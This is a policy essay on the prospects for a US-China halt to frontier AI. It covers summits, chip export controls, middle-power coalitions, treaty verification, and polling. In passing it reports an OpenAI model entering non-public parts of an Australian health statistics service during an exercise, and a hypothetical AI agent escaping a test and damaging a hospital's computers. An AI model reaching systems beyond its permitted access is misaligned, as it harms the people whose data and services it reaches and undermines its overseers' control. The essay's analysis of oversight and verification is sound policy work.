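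Defenders of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal can reply that nuclear deterrence also had vague limits in its early years, and that a threat can work without being certain. This is a fair point about deterring bids for sudden dominance. It applies less to a loss of control, because two countries that advance side by side may never alarm each other enough to attack, and could still both build systems that neither can control. The proposal would not start a halt, but it could support one by making a breakout more dangerous for the country attempting it.

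### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The two governments now talk regularly about the risks of AI, but neither has offered to limit its own development.

The United States and China first discussed those risks at a high level in Woodside, California, in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The next year, a large American delegation went to Switzerland with high hopes, but the Chinese side treated the Americans' concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally views any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Even so, the two countries agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

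The second Trump administration had little interest in continuing talks with China until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing with its ability to break into computer systems. Within weeks, the White House was exploring an emergency channel with Beijing. This is decent evidence that governments can quickly revise their view of the danger, though so far the alarm has led only to talks.

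Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May and in Washington in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's official list of results from the September summit. The seventh item is an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first round of the dialogue took place a few days before the summit, as part of trade talks in the United States.

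After the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said that China wanted to stop American progress, and put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". In the terms of the illustration, he spoke like a leader who expects to win the race and sees little risk in running it. A government with such a leader is the hardest kind to bring into an agreement.

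It isn't clear that Beijing accepts Trump's estimate of the lead. In May, *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, put the lead at months, not years. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If both governments think they would probably win, both have the incentives of the leader in the second table, even though at least one must be wrong.

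Xi has sounded more cautious than Trump, but his government has not endorsed a slowdown. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that he said in Washington that AI must develop under human control. That can mean many things short of a halt, such as having a person approve a missile launch. In the week before the summit, China's Foreign Ministry rejected American AI companies' calls to slow development and warned against "spreading panic", according to an Axios report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”*. The ministry wanted countries to promote open and inclusive AI that benefits everyone.

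The incident channel is the most practical result so far, though much of it is undecided. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be one likely reason for an alert. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share with each other. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

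A working communication channel could still help a later halt by preventing false alarms. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and damaged a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington could explain the accident before Beijing took it for an attack. The channel itself would not make either country want to stop, but an honest account of a frightening accident might, by raising both governments' estimates of the risk.

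Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the dialogue for the United States, set out somewhat larger aims on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for superintelligence, his term for AI in general, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

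Bessent described a more definite understanding, that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. He added that this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes the understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. That probably made the understanding easy to agree to, since it doesn't stop either side from doing anything it currently wants to do.

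The second round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether the meeting took place, and no result had become public by 5 December. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. McGuire suspects that the modest results of the September summit are close to the most the present relationship allows.

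### Chips as leverage and as a grievance

The United States limits which AI chips China can buy. Relaxing those limits is probably the most valuable thing it could offer China in return for a halt, but the limits are also one of China's main reasons to distrust American proposals.

The leverage grew in November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when the US government announced a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries' data centres. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had forecast that chips rented abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If the United States enforces its rules well, China could therefore lose more than a third of that compute.

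In the illustration, the controls make China expect to lose the race, which gives it more reason to accept a halt and means weaker inspections would be enough to ensure it complies. But they also make the United States more confident of winning, and so less willing to stop. The United States can use the controls as leverage for a halt only if it is prepared to give them up in exchange.

It has shown no sign of this so far. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in September that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda of the AI talks, according to the Chinese business outlet Caixin's *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026). He had also said after the May summit that the leaders did not discuss them there. These controls took over the 2024 talks in Switzerland. Leaving them out has probably made it easier to keep the current talks going, but it also removes the obvious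 bargain.

The new rule must look odd to Chinese officials. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, so Bessent's department was tightening the controls while he prepared to discuss shared risks. Officials who already suspected that American talk of AI safety was a way to hold China back would have had little reason to change their minds.

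China also has leverage, because it produces minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which many saw as retaliation for American chip controls. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China later suspended the ban and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. China's Commerce Ministry says the new chip rule violates the two leaders' understandings, and has threatened countermeasures. Beijing is waiting for now to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. Xi also has a domestic reason to wait, because he wants calm relations before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027.

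The trade truce between the United States and China, which expires on 10 January, shows that they can hold back from hurting each other when both would suffer, even while they distrust each other. But their latest extension, agreed in September, was for only two months, and such short terms suit tariffs better than AI. A government can put a tariff back overnight if talks fail. If an AI halt came up for renewal every two months, each side would have to prepare for a race before every deadline.

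American leverage may also shrink. Trump signalled in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a powerful chip but not its best. Five months later, according to CSIS, none had reportedly reached China because the Communist Party was restricting purchases. In November, Bessent still saw few orders, and thought this was because China was building its own chip industry. Opponents of the export controls, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, have long argued that the controls speed up this effort. Bessent believes China is "probably many years behind". If he is right, Washington still has time to use the controls in negotiations, but they will give it less leverage each year.

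Lifting the controls outright in exchange for a halt could undermine the halt, because China could use the extra chips in a secret project. A safer offer would supply chips only to data centres that international inspectors monitor. China would get computing power for its hospitals and factories, and would lose it if it cheated. Beijing would have to accept foreign inspectors in its most advanced data centres, but any enforceable halt would require that anyway.

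### What other countries can do

In the illustration, a country with no chance of building superintelligence first gets 50 from a halt, 0 from a race that goes well and −100 from a race that goes badly, so it should want a halt however small the risk. This is a little exaggerated, because the winner might share new medicines or cheap software, and some governments may expect to do well as America's friends. But a typical middle power (an influential country that is not a superpower) has less to gain from a race than the United States or China and as much to lose from a catastrophe.

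Other countries can raise the issue at the United Nations, but this gives them little power over the two that matter most, the United States and China. At the General Assembly in September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, backed a Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. With less than a month to go, no such binding agreement exists. The UN has also created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it, but neither can order a country to do anything. The Security Council can, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

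The US government's attitude is another obstacle. According to VOA, Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, again meaning AI in general. China is friendlier to a UN role and has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai, but its proposals focus more on spreading the benefits of AI than on restraining the most advanced systems. A country that wants a halt therefore can't simply side with China against the United States.

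Some campaigners want middle powers to act without waiting for the United States or China. In 2025, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and several colleagues proposed that these countries form a coalition. Members would ban the development of superintelligence at home and use trade restrictions to press others to join. The coalition would become more powerful as it grew, until even a superpower might lose less by joining than by resisting.

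A coalition's strength would depend on which countries joined. Fifty countries that buy AI services would have some influence as customers. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could have far more, because the world's leading chipmakers depend on their factories, machines and materials. If these countries cut off supplies to a superpower, its existing chips would keep running, but its growth would soon slow. If world AI capacity triples every year, about two thirds of the capacity in use a year from now will come from chips that don't exist yet, so a superpower that lost its supply would have about a third of the compute it had planned on by then.

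The countries with the most leverage would also take the biggest risks by using it. Taiwan relies on American support against China, which claims the island. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan are American allies, and ASML's machines contain American parts that Washington could withhold. The US government can also punish its partners through trade, and in late November it announced plans for new tariffs on several of the largest ones. A chip embargo against the United States is therefore very unlikely while Washington opposes a halt. If Washington and Beijing agreed to a halt, the same countries could help both sides track every new chip and cut off anyone who cheated.

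Middle powers can ask for less in the meantime, starting with a warning when something goes wrong. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed to build would connect only the United States and China, so Australia would need a separate arrangement to be sure of hearing about the next case.

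## Could a halt be verified, and for how long?

A government that fears stopping alone will want a way to check on its rival before it agrees to a halt. It also has to defend the agreement at home, where generals and opposition politicians will ask how it knows that the other side has stopped. Trust alone would be a poor answer in Washington or Beijing. Weak verification can therefore cause an agreement to fail even if neither side has cheated.

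Even governments that intend to honour a halt need verification. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, who helped write a plan for a ten-year halt, said in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that it is hard to make a deal if you can't prove to the other side that you are keeping it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says the checks should be confidential as well as trusted. Confidentiality matters because few governments will open their best data centres to inspections that a rival could use for spying.

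Inspectors cannot see an algorithm from outside a building, so nearly every proposal starts with chips.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft treaty by four researchers at MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so nobody could legally train another like it from scratch. The drafters set the limit this low because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the result is dangerous.

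The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its governing council. They would need other countries, because a deal between the two alone might last only a couple of years before somebody else caught up. Each could also use its own intelligence services to check on the other.

The coalition would first have to find the world's AI chips. Police and intelligence agencies would search for them through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand to see a suspicious site. The coalition would track new chips from the factory onwards. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect any serious AI company but not a student with a gaming computer.

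At least with today's methods, a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could not break the main ban in any useful time. On the chip assumptions in the earlier training-run example, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and five years to reach 10^24.

At first, inspectors would have continuing access to the chips, to see whether they were running old models or training new ones. One clue is how much data the chips exchange, because training a large model on thousands of chips requires a great deal of communication between them, while a small group can answer a customer's question alone. Inspectors could restrict the connections between groups and check the cables without reading anybody's data. The drafters hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips will eventually do much of this work, so that fewer inspectors need to be on site.

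The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or makes the treaty harder to verify, with exemptions for narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The drafters think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could monitor this research by interviewing them and protecting whistleblowers. In medium-sized training runs, companies could use only methods on an approved list. A new method would suggest that someone had done banned research.

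If inspectors found a violation, members would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. But inspections would not stop a government that openly withdrew from the treaty. Because the treaty leaves existing chips intact, a government with a million H100s could complete a run of 10^27 operations, a thousand times the limit, in about a month.

*AI breakout time*, a proposal on LessWrong, borrows a concept from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to describe this danger. Breakout time is how long a country would need to reach the forbidden goal once it decided to cheat, and the Iran deal aimed to keep it at a year or more. Halting AI at a higher level of capability would shorten it, because a cheating country would have less left to develop. MIRI's drafters accept that scrapping the chips and the factories might lengthen the breakout time to a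 decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using existing AI, and because they wanted a treaty that governments might sign.

The drafters also concede that the world would lose some benefits of better AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, and secrets might leak through inspections. They accept that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and centralise computing, but think an unregulated race would concentrate power even more.

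People who want a deal still refer to the draft. On 1 December, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) linked to it as one model for an agreement between the United States and China. The drafters said in November 2025 that it would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but AI has advanced a good deal since then.

### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed building a halt into AI chips. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips. As the new chips became plentiful, governments would retire the older ones, so a country that later wanted to race would first have to build new hardware.

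Training changes a model's numbers and inference doesn't, so an inference-only chip can restrict the operations that only training needs. In the most extreme version, the manufacturer builds the numbers of one approved model into the circuits, so the chip can run that model but never alter it. Such chips already exist but have sold poorly, which *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday) attributes to how often companies replace their models. A halt would remove that problem. Scientists could still use some training-capable chips for declared research in supervised "preserves".

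This would be easier to sell to investors than MIRI's treaty, because the world could keep building data centres and AI companies could keep serving more customers. It would also ease the problem Gan found in agreements that let compute keep growing, because most of the growth would be in chips that are no use for training.

The plan works only if governments control chip production, and the supply chain gives them several places to do it. Moving one of ASML's most advanced lithography machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and the mirrors all come from one German firm, Zeiss. Only a few places supply refined rare earths and high-purity quartz. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, adds that just three firms make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and that TSMC dominates the packaging that joins it to the processor. The survey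 concludes that factories for frontier AI chips are too large and complex for anyone to build in secret today. Some of the same factories also make phone chips, but *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that the two kinds of chip differ enough for monitors to stop AI chip production while phone chip production continues.

China is weakening parts of this chain. According to AI Central, its largest chipmaker, SMIC, planned to double its output of 7-nanometre chips in 2026 and was testing a 5-nanometre process, both with older lithography machines. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) describes Beijing's restrictions on buying American chips. Together, these changes are reducing foreign suppliers' power to force a halt on China. If China agreed to one, inspectors would still need to watch only a few large Chinese factories.

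Eichengreen and his co-authors think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They admit that the United States and China may not have the patience for it, that it could fail without a thorough count of existing chips, and that today's AI companies might become privileged monopolists. The pause also has a technical weakness, because AI companies increasingly use existing models to write exercises and examples for training new ones. A cheater could do that work on legal inference chips and would then need fewer hidden chips for the rest of the training.

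### How better algorithms erode a limit

How long a limit on operations stays useful depends on how quickly training methods improve. If the number of operations needed for a given result falls by a factor of g each year, it will fall a hundredfold in log(100) / log(g) years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until a result that needs 10^26 operations today needs only 10^24 | Operations needed after 5 years | Operations needed after 10 years |
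|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 years | 3 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 4 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^21 |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 10^22 | 2 × 10^18 |

MIRI's drafters assumed a threefold efficiency gain each year, from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho published with other colleagues in December 2025, put the gain at about sixfold. The bottom right figure in the table, 2 × 10^18 operations, is a reason to be cautious about extending such a trend, because a single H100 could perform that many in little more than an hour. Efficiency gains will probably run out long before that point. But even the first few years are a serious problem. After 2.6 years of sixfold gains, the coalition would have to lower its ban from 10^24 to 10^22 operations to keep forbidding the same models, and the allowance of 16 unmonitored chips would shrink to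 a fraction of one chip, so inspectors would be looking for ordinary computers.

This is why MIRI's drafters want to restrict research, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". If the restrictions cut the yearly gain to 20%, a hundredfold fall in the operations needed would take 25 years. That may be achievable, because past gains came from a large industry with more chips to experiment on every year, and a halt would remove the industry and many of the experiments. Nobody knows how far the rate would fall. Progress can also come in jumps. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

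Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that training a frontier model takes less compute than many people had assumed. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates have typically been too high. A ban on training runs above 10^26 operations would therefore have missed most of the models a leading company released that year. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability, though compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

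Fithian's estimate for frontier training is much larger. He thinks OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, they would have performed at least 4 × 10^26 operations. Both figures can be right, because companies train different models in different ways, but a treaty has to be designed for the smaller one. Ten thousand H100s could perform 10^26 operations in less than ten months.

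Detection becomes difficult at about that number of chips. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of *How to Catch a GPU* by its authors, says that a halt seems enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100s or the equivalent. Suppose that a model well beyond today's best would need 300,000. Algorithms would have to become 30 times more efficient before a project to train it could hide. That would take 1.9 years if efficiency grew sixfold each year, and 4.9 years if it doubled each year. For the halt to last ten years, efficiency could improve by no more than about 40% a year.

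This calculation ignores how the supply of training-capable chips would shrink under the hardwired pause. As governments retired these chips and the hidden ones wore out, a cheat would find it harder to assemble even 10,000. The estimate of a decade is plausible if the supply shrinks quickly and research slows down a lot, but it looks too optimistic if algorithms keep improving at anything like their recent pace.

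### Existing chips and secret state projects

New chips are much easier to track than chips already sold, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI. Only a few factories make the chips, but those already sold are spread across thousands of sites and many owners. Fithian is not very worried about this, because expensive equipment leaves a long paper trail. For example, a business that buys $10 million worth of computers will report the purchase to the authorities to claim the tax savings.

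On 1 October 2026, American police arrested the owner of a California server business. An indictment alleges that more than $300 million worth of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. *5G CATS* (2026) notes that in this and similar cases, investigators used shipping and payment records to trace the chips months or years later, which is fast enough for a prosecution but could be too slow for a treaty.

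Epoch AI estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China. A census that found 98% of them would miss about 13,000, enough for a project of the size that inspectors may struggle to detect. MIRI's drafters are right that the absolute number of missing chips matters more than the share, because inspectors could account for nearly all the world's chips and still miss enough for a dangerous project.

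Smugglers hide chips from American officials, but not necessarily from Chinese ones. If the Chinese government sincerely wanted a halt, it could probably find most of the smuggled chips by offering their owners an amnesty. If it did not want one, it would already have a large stock of chips that the United States cannot count. China would face the same problem on a larger scale, because the United States has about seven times as much AI compute and therefore far more places where it might hide some.

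A state has ways to hide a project that a company lacks. It can put chips on a military base, invent a reason for the electricity use, and punish anyone who talks. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 100,000 of them use as much electricity as more than 100,000 American homes. Ten thousand use a tenth of that, about 14 megawatts, which a large factory could explain. *How to Catch a GPU* concedes that when a government actively conceals a site, inspectors cannot rule it out with full confidence even at 100,000 chips, as a reader pointed out in the LessWrong discussion of *Is a pause enforceable?*

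By Epoch's figures, China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025, so a training run with 100,000 of them would use a twentieth of its stock. This makes it less reassuring than Fithian suggests that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. The main limit on a secret project is that it would have to do more than repeat an old training run. Its researchers would also need chips for experiments, and they could not learn from published work if research had stopped elsewhere.

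### Research that needs few chips

Someone can invent a better training method with a whiteboard and a small cluster. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers what inspectors could do about this if they were already monitoring the vast majority of AI chips. One option is to run automatic filters over every prompt to AI models and every response, to spot banned research. Even then, according to the paper, inspectors could not rule out that people were developing algorithms in secret data centres and using them there.

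Those filters would be necessary because AI models can now do much of the research themselves. MIRI's drafters wanted a halt before that point. Their plan mainly controls training, and they warned that also controlling inference would require more invasive measures. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists limits on inference among the powers authorities might need to prevent misuse or automated AI research. By Amodei's account, automated research has already begun. A treaty signed today would therefore require much closer monitoring of how existing models are used than one signed when the draft came out.

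This also weakens the argument that few people have the skills to do the banned research. A government can interview 10,000 human researchers, but not copies of a model running on a server it does not know about. Inference needs relatively few chips, so a small hidden site could run many copies doing research. They would still need chips to test their ideas at scale, which gives inspectors another chance to detect the work. That need is the best reason to think that controlling chips would slow secret research even if it could not stop it.

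Monitoring inference could provoke strong political opposition. Voters who accept inspectors in data centres may still object to having their conversations filtered, and companies would worry about exposing trade secrets in their employees' questions. The hardwired pause offers a less contentious partial answer, since its chips could block any model that had not passed a safety review. Regulators could approve only models that are poor at AI research, but these might also be poor at the ordinary programming that customers pay for.

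### Inspections and secrets

The data centres that inspectors most need to see may also hold military plans, medical records and companies' most closely guarded models. A Chinese inspector might learn how an American company trains its models, even if the company obeyed every rule. If the halt later collapsed, that knowledge could speed up the race that the inspection was meant to prevent.

Checks on equipment avoid some of this, because an inspector can count chips, measure electricity use and examine cables without opening a file. But companies are learning to train models over slower connections between distant sites, which makes inspecting cables less informative. *The Closing Window* warns that such problems make each other worse, because distributed training is more useful to a cheat who also has untracked chips.

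Who operates the checks also matters. Bills introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 would require controlled chips to carry a mechanism that verifies their location. A commentary published by Fudan University in Shanghai objected that this could bring servers at research institutions in Europe and Asia within reach of American regulators. American lawmakers wanted to stop smuggling, but the device looks like foreign surveillance to a Chinese reader. A treaty would need devices that both countries had inspected, and probably taken apart, before either allowed them in its data centres.

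In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) uses this precedent to counter the claim that rivals cannot check each other. For 13 years, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. They could measure what left the gates without learning everything that happened inside.

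### Critics who think China would cheat

The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* calls a pacing agreement with China "unverifiable by its nature". It argues that AI progress emits no gas for a satellite to detect and that no inspectors could check every company in a vast authoritarian country, so an agreement would slow down only the United States. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* doubts that anyone can control a capability once the knowledge has spread. When the US government made Anthropic suspend its most capable models in June 2026, the company noted that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability that had caused the alarm.

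A critic could also argue that identical inspections would give Beijing more assurance than Washington. Journalists, courts, elections or engineers who quit and talk could expose or end a secret American project, while a Chinese engineer who talked might go to prison. The number of chips needed to cheat is falling, so Washington's assurance would shrink each year. And if superintelligence is as powerful as supporters of a halt believe, a single missed project could decide the future, which was not true of a single missed missile.

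China has no international AI inspectors today because no treaty provides for them. Inspectors would count chips and look at how people used them, so they would not have to measure "progress". Satellites can see large data centres and the power lines that feed them. Even in a large country, a large cluster would leave traces, because it needs specialised equipment, a great deal of electricity and skilled staff. Verification doesn't have to be perfect. In the earlier example with two equal rivals, inspectors who caught only a quarter of secret projects would deter a government that saw a 20% risk of catastrophe.

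The difference between an open and a closed society is a harder objection to answer. American intelligence agencies can make up for some of it, and a treaty could give inspectors the right to interview Chinese researchers abroad, accompanied by their families, though Beijing might well refuse. The critics' best point is that dangerous projects are getting smaller. The Cold War offers little help here, because missiles stayed the same size throughout a treaty's life, while the size of a dangerous training run may shrink. A halt to the largest training runs could be verified today, contrary to what the critics claim, but they may be right about a halt in its tenth year if research continues.

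### Which tools exist

| Tool | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Export licences, sales and tax records | In use, but they often don't show where a chip ended up |
| Satellite images, electricity data, informants | In use; best against large sites |
| Foreign inspectors on sensitive sites | Long used for weapons; no agreement yet for AI data centres |
| Automatic filters on what people ask AI models | Companies use them on their own services; no version that rival governments share |
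| Chips built to run one model | On sale in small numbers, but not designed for a treaty |
| Chips that prove what they are doing, or refuse banned work | Mostly designs and prototypes |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed hardware mechanisms by whether they would monitor chips, verify claims about them or enforce rules. Ansari did this because policy proposals often rely on such mechanisms, though engineers have hardly examined whether they would work. Inventors keep proposing new mechanisms, such as the one in *5G CATS*, which would authorise chips through mobile phone networks.

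The export controls show that governments can do a lot with the older tools, though clumsily. Under the American rule on remote access, data centres that already supplied large amounts of compute to Chinese companies had 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. Within weeks, Nvidia had reportedly stopped server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. One cloud executive complained that nobody knew how to apply for the licence. A government can evidently cut off new chips to a whole region very quickly, but it has much less control over the servers already there.

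Building the missing tools takes money and time more than political agreement, so governments could start before they want a halt. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues urge the United States to speed up work on verification, even though they are unsure whether slowing AI would be wise. The two governments could also practise by letting each other's inspectors try to tell training from inference in one ordinary commercial data centre that holds no secrets, with no obligation to stop anything.

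## Do voters and investors make a halt more or less likely?

Even if inspectors could verify a halt, voters could remove the governments that agreed to it, and AI investors would have strong reasons to fight it. In the United States, which hosts most of the world's AI compute, a large majority wants AI slowed or regulated, but very few people choose a candidate for that reason.

A single poll number may measure which side people favour, how strongly they feel, or the issue's salience, meaning how much it affects their vote. It can therefore hide a gap between support and salience. Nearly everyone favours clean rivers, for instance, but the issue decides few elections.

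### Support for slowing or stopping AI

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% of American adults in February 2026 thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. This shows general concern more than support for a particular policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports a survey of 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025 that asked about policies. It found that 64% favoured an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until someone proves it safe, 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development, and 5% favoured going as fast as possible.

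Since 64% and 73% add up to 137%, at least 37% of people supported both, although a pause would rule out even slow development. Many of them were probably asking for caution rather than choosing between two plans. In a fuller analysis, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that most people expected companies to build superhuman AI anyway. This resignation may be one reason they don't vote on the issue.

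The best evidence on how a question's wording changes voters' answers comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026. Respondents chose between a temporary ban and an alternative, and only the alternative varied between versions of the question. The ban covered any AI more powerful than today's and would last until research proved such systems safe. Respondents also said whether they agreed with a conditional version of a ban.

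| What voters had to decide | For the ban or condition | Against it | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| A temporary ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Whether companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | 82% | 8% | 10% |

A campaigner could therefore truthfully report 21%, 63% or 82% support from the same thousand people. The respondents came from online panels that anyone can join, and the margin of error was about four points, but neither could explain differences this large.

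The 21% probably understates how many people would accept a ban. The question described standards that would prevent AI from helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control, and a voter who believed the standards would work had little reason to want a ban as well. Supporters of a halt think nobody yet knows how to write such standards. The 82% probably overstates support for a conditional pause, because it is easy to agree with a statement that mentions no drawbacks. Still, it suggests that it is much easier to win support for a conditional pause than for something called a ban.

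Worried voters feel more strongly than excited ones. In the same survey, 34% of voters were "mostly concerned" about the growth of AI and only 5% "mostly excited". Concern was 41% among voters under 35 and 73% among those 65 and older, who are also more likely to vote. The age gap may be narrowing, since Gallup found that Americans' views of AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, most of all among young adults.

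Nobody seems to have published a sound survey of whether people in China would support a halt. International surveys that include China mostly reach urban, educated internet users and measure whether they think AI does more good than harm. Chinese respondents are usually much more positive than Americans, but somebody who likes today's AI could still oppose superintelligence. Public opinion would also matter less in China because its government doesn't face competitive elections.

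### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, signed it, and so did Susan Rice, once Barack Obama's national security adviser. More than 100,000 other people added their names.

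Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, used the statement in February 2026 to urge the British government to lead negotiations for a moratorium. The statement is good evidence that the idea has support on both the left and the right. But signing requires very little sacrifice, and a politician would need to know how many signatories would still support a ban that reduced their savings.

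Under the condition about public support, scientists alone could not lift a ban. A government that wanted to resume development would have to win over a public that might have grown used to the halt.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres. Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development* that the side that wanted limits won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, counted 46 wins for the side that wanted limits out of 47 measures in the year up to 13 November.

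The margins were often wide. Trenton, Ohio, banned data centres above 25 megawatts with 80% of the vote, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Organisers in Ohio are now collecting signatures for a state constitutional ban on large data centres.

But these votes will do little to restrain frontier AI. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* points out that many of the measures apply only above a threshold, typically 25 megawatts, or for a limited time, such as 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a data centre just under the 25-megawatt limit could hold almost 18,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in under six months. A developer who wants a larger data centre can build it in another town.

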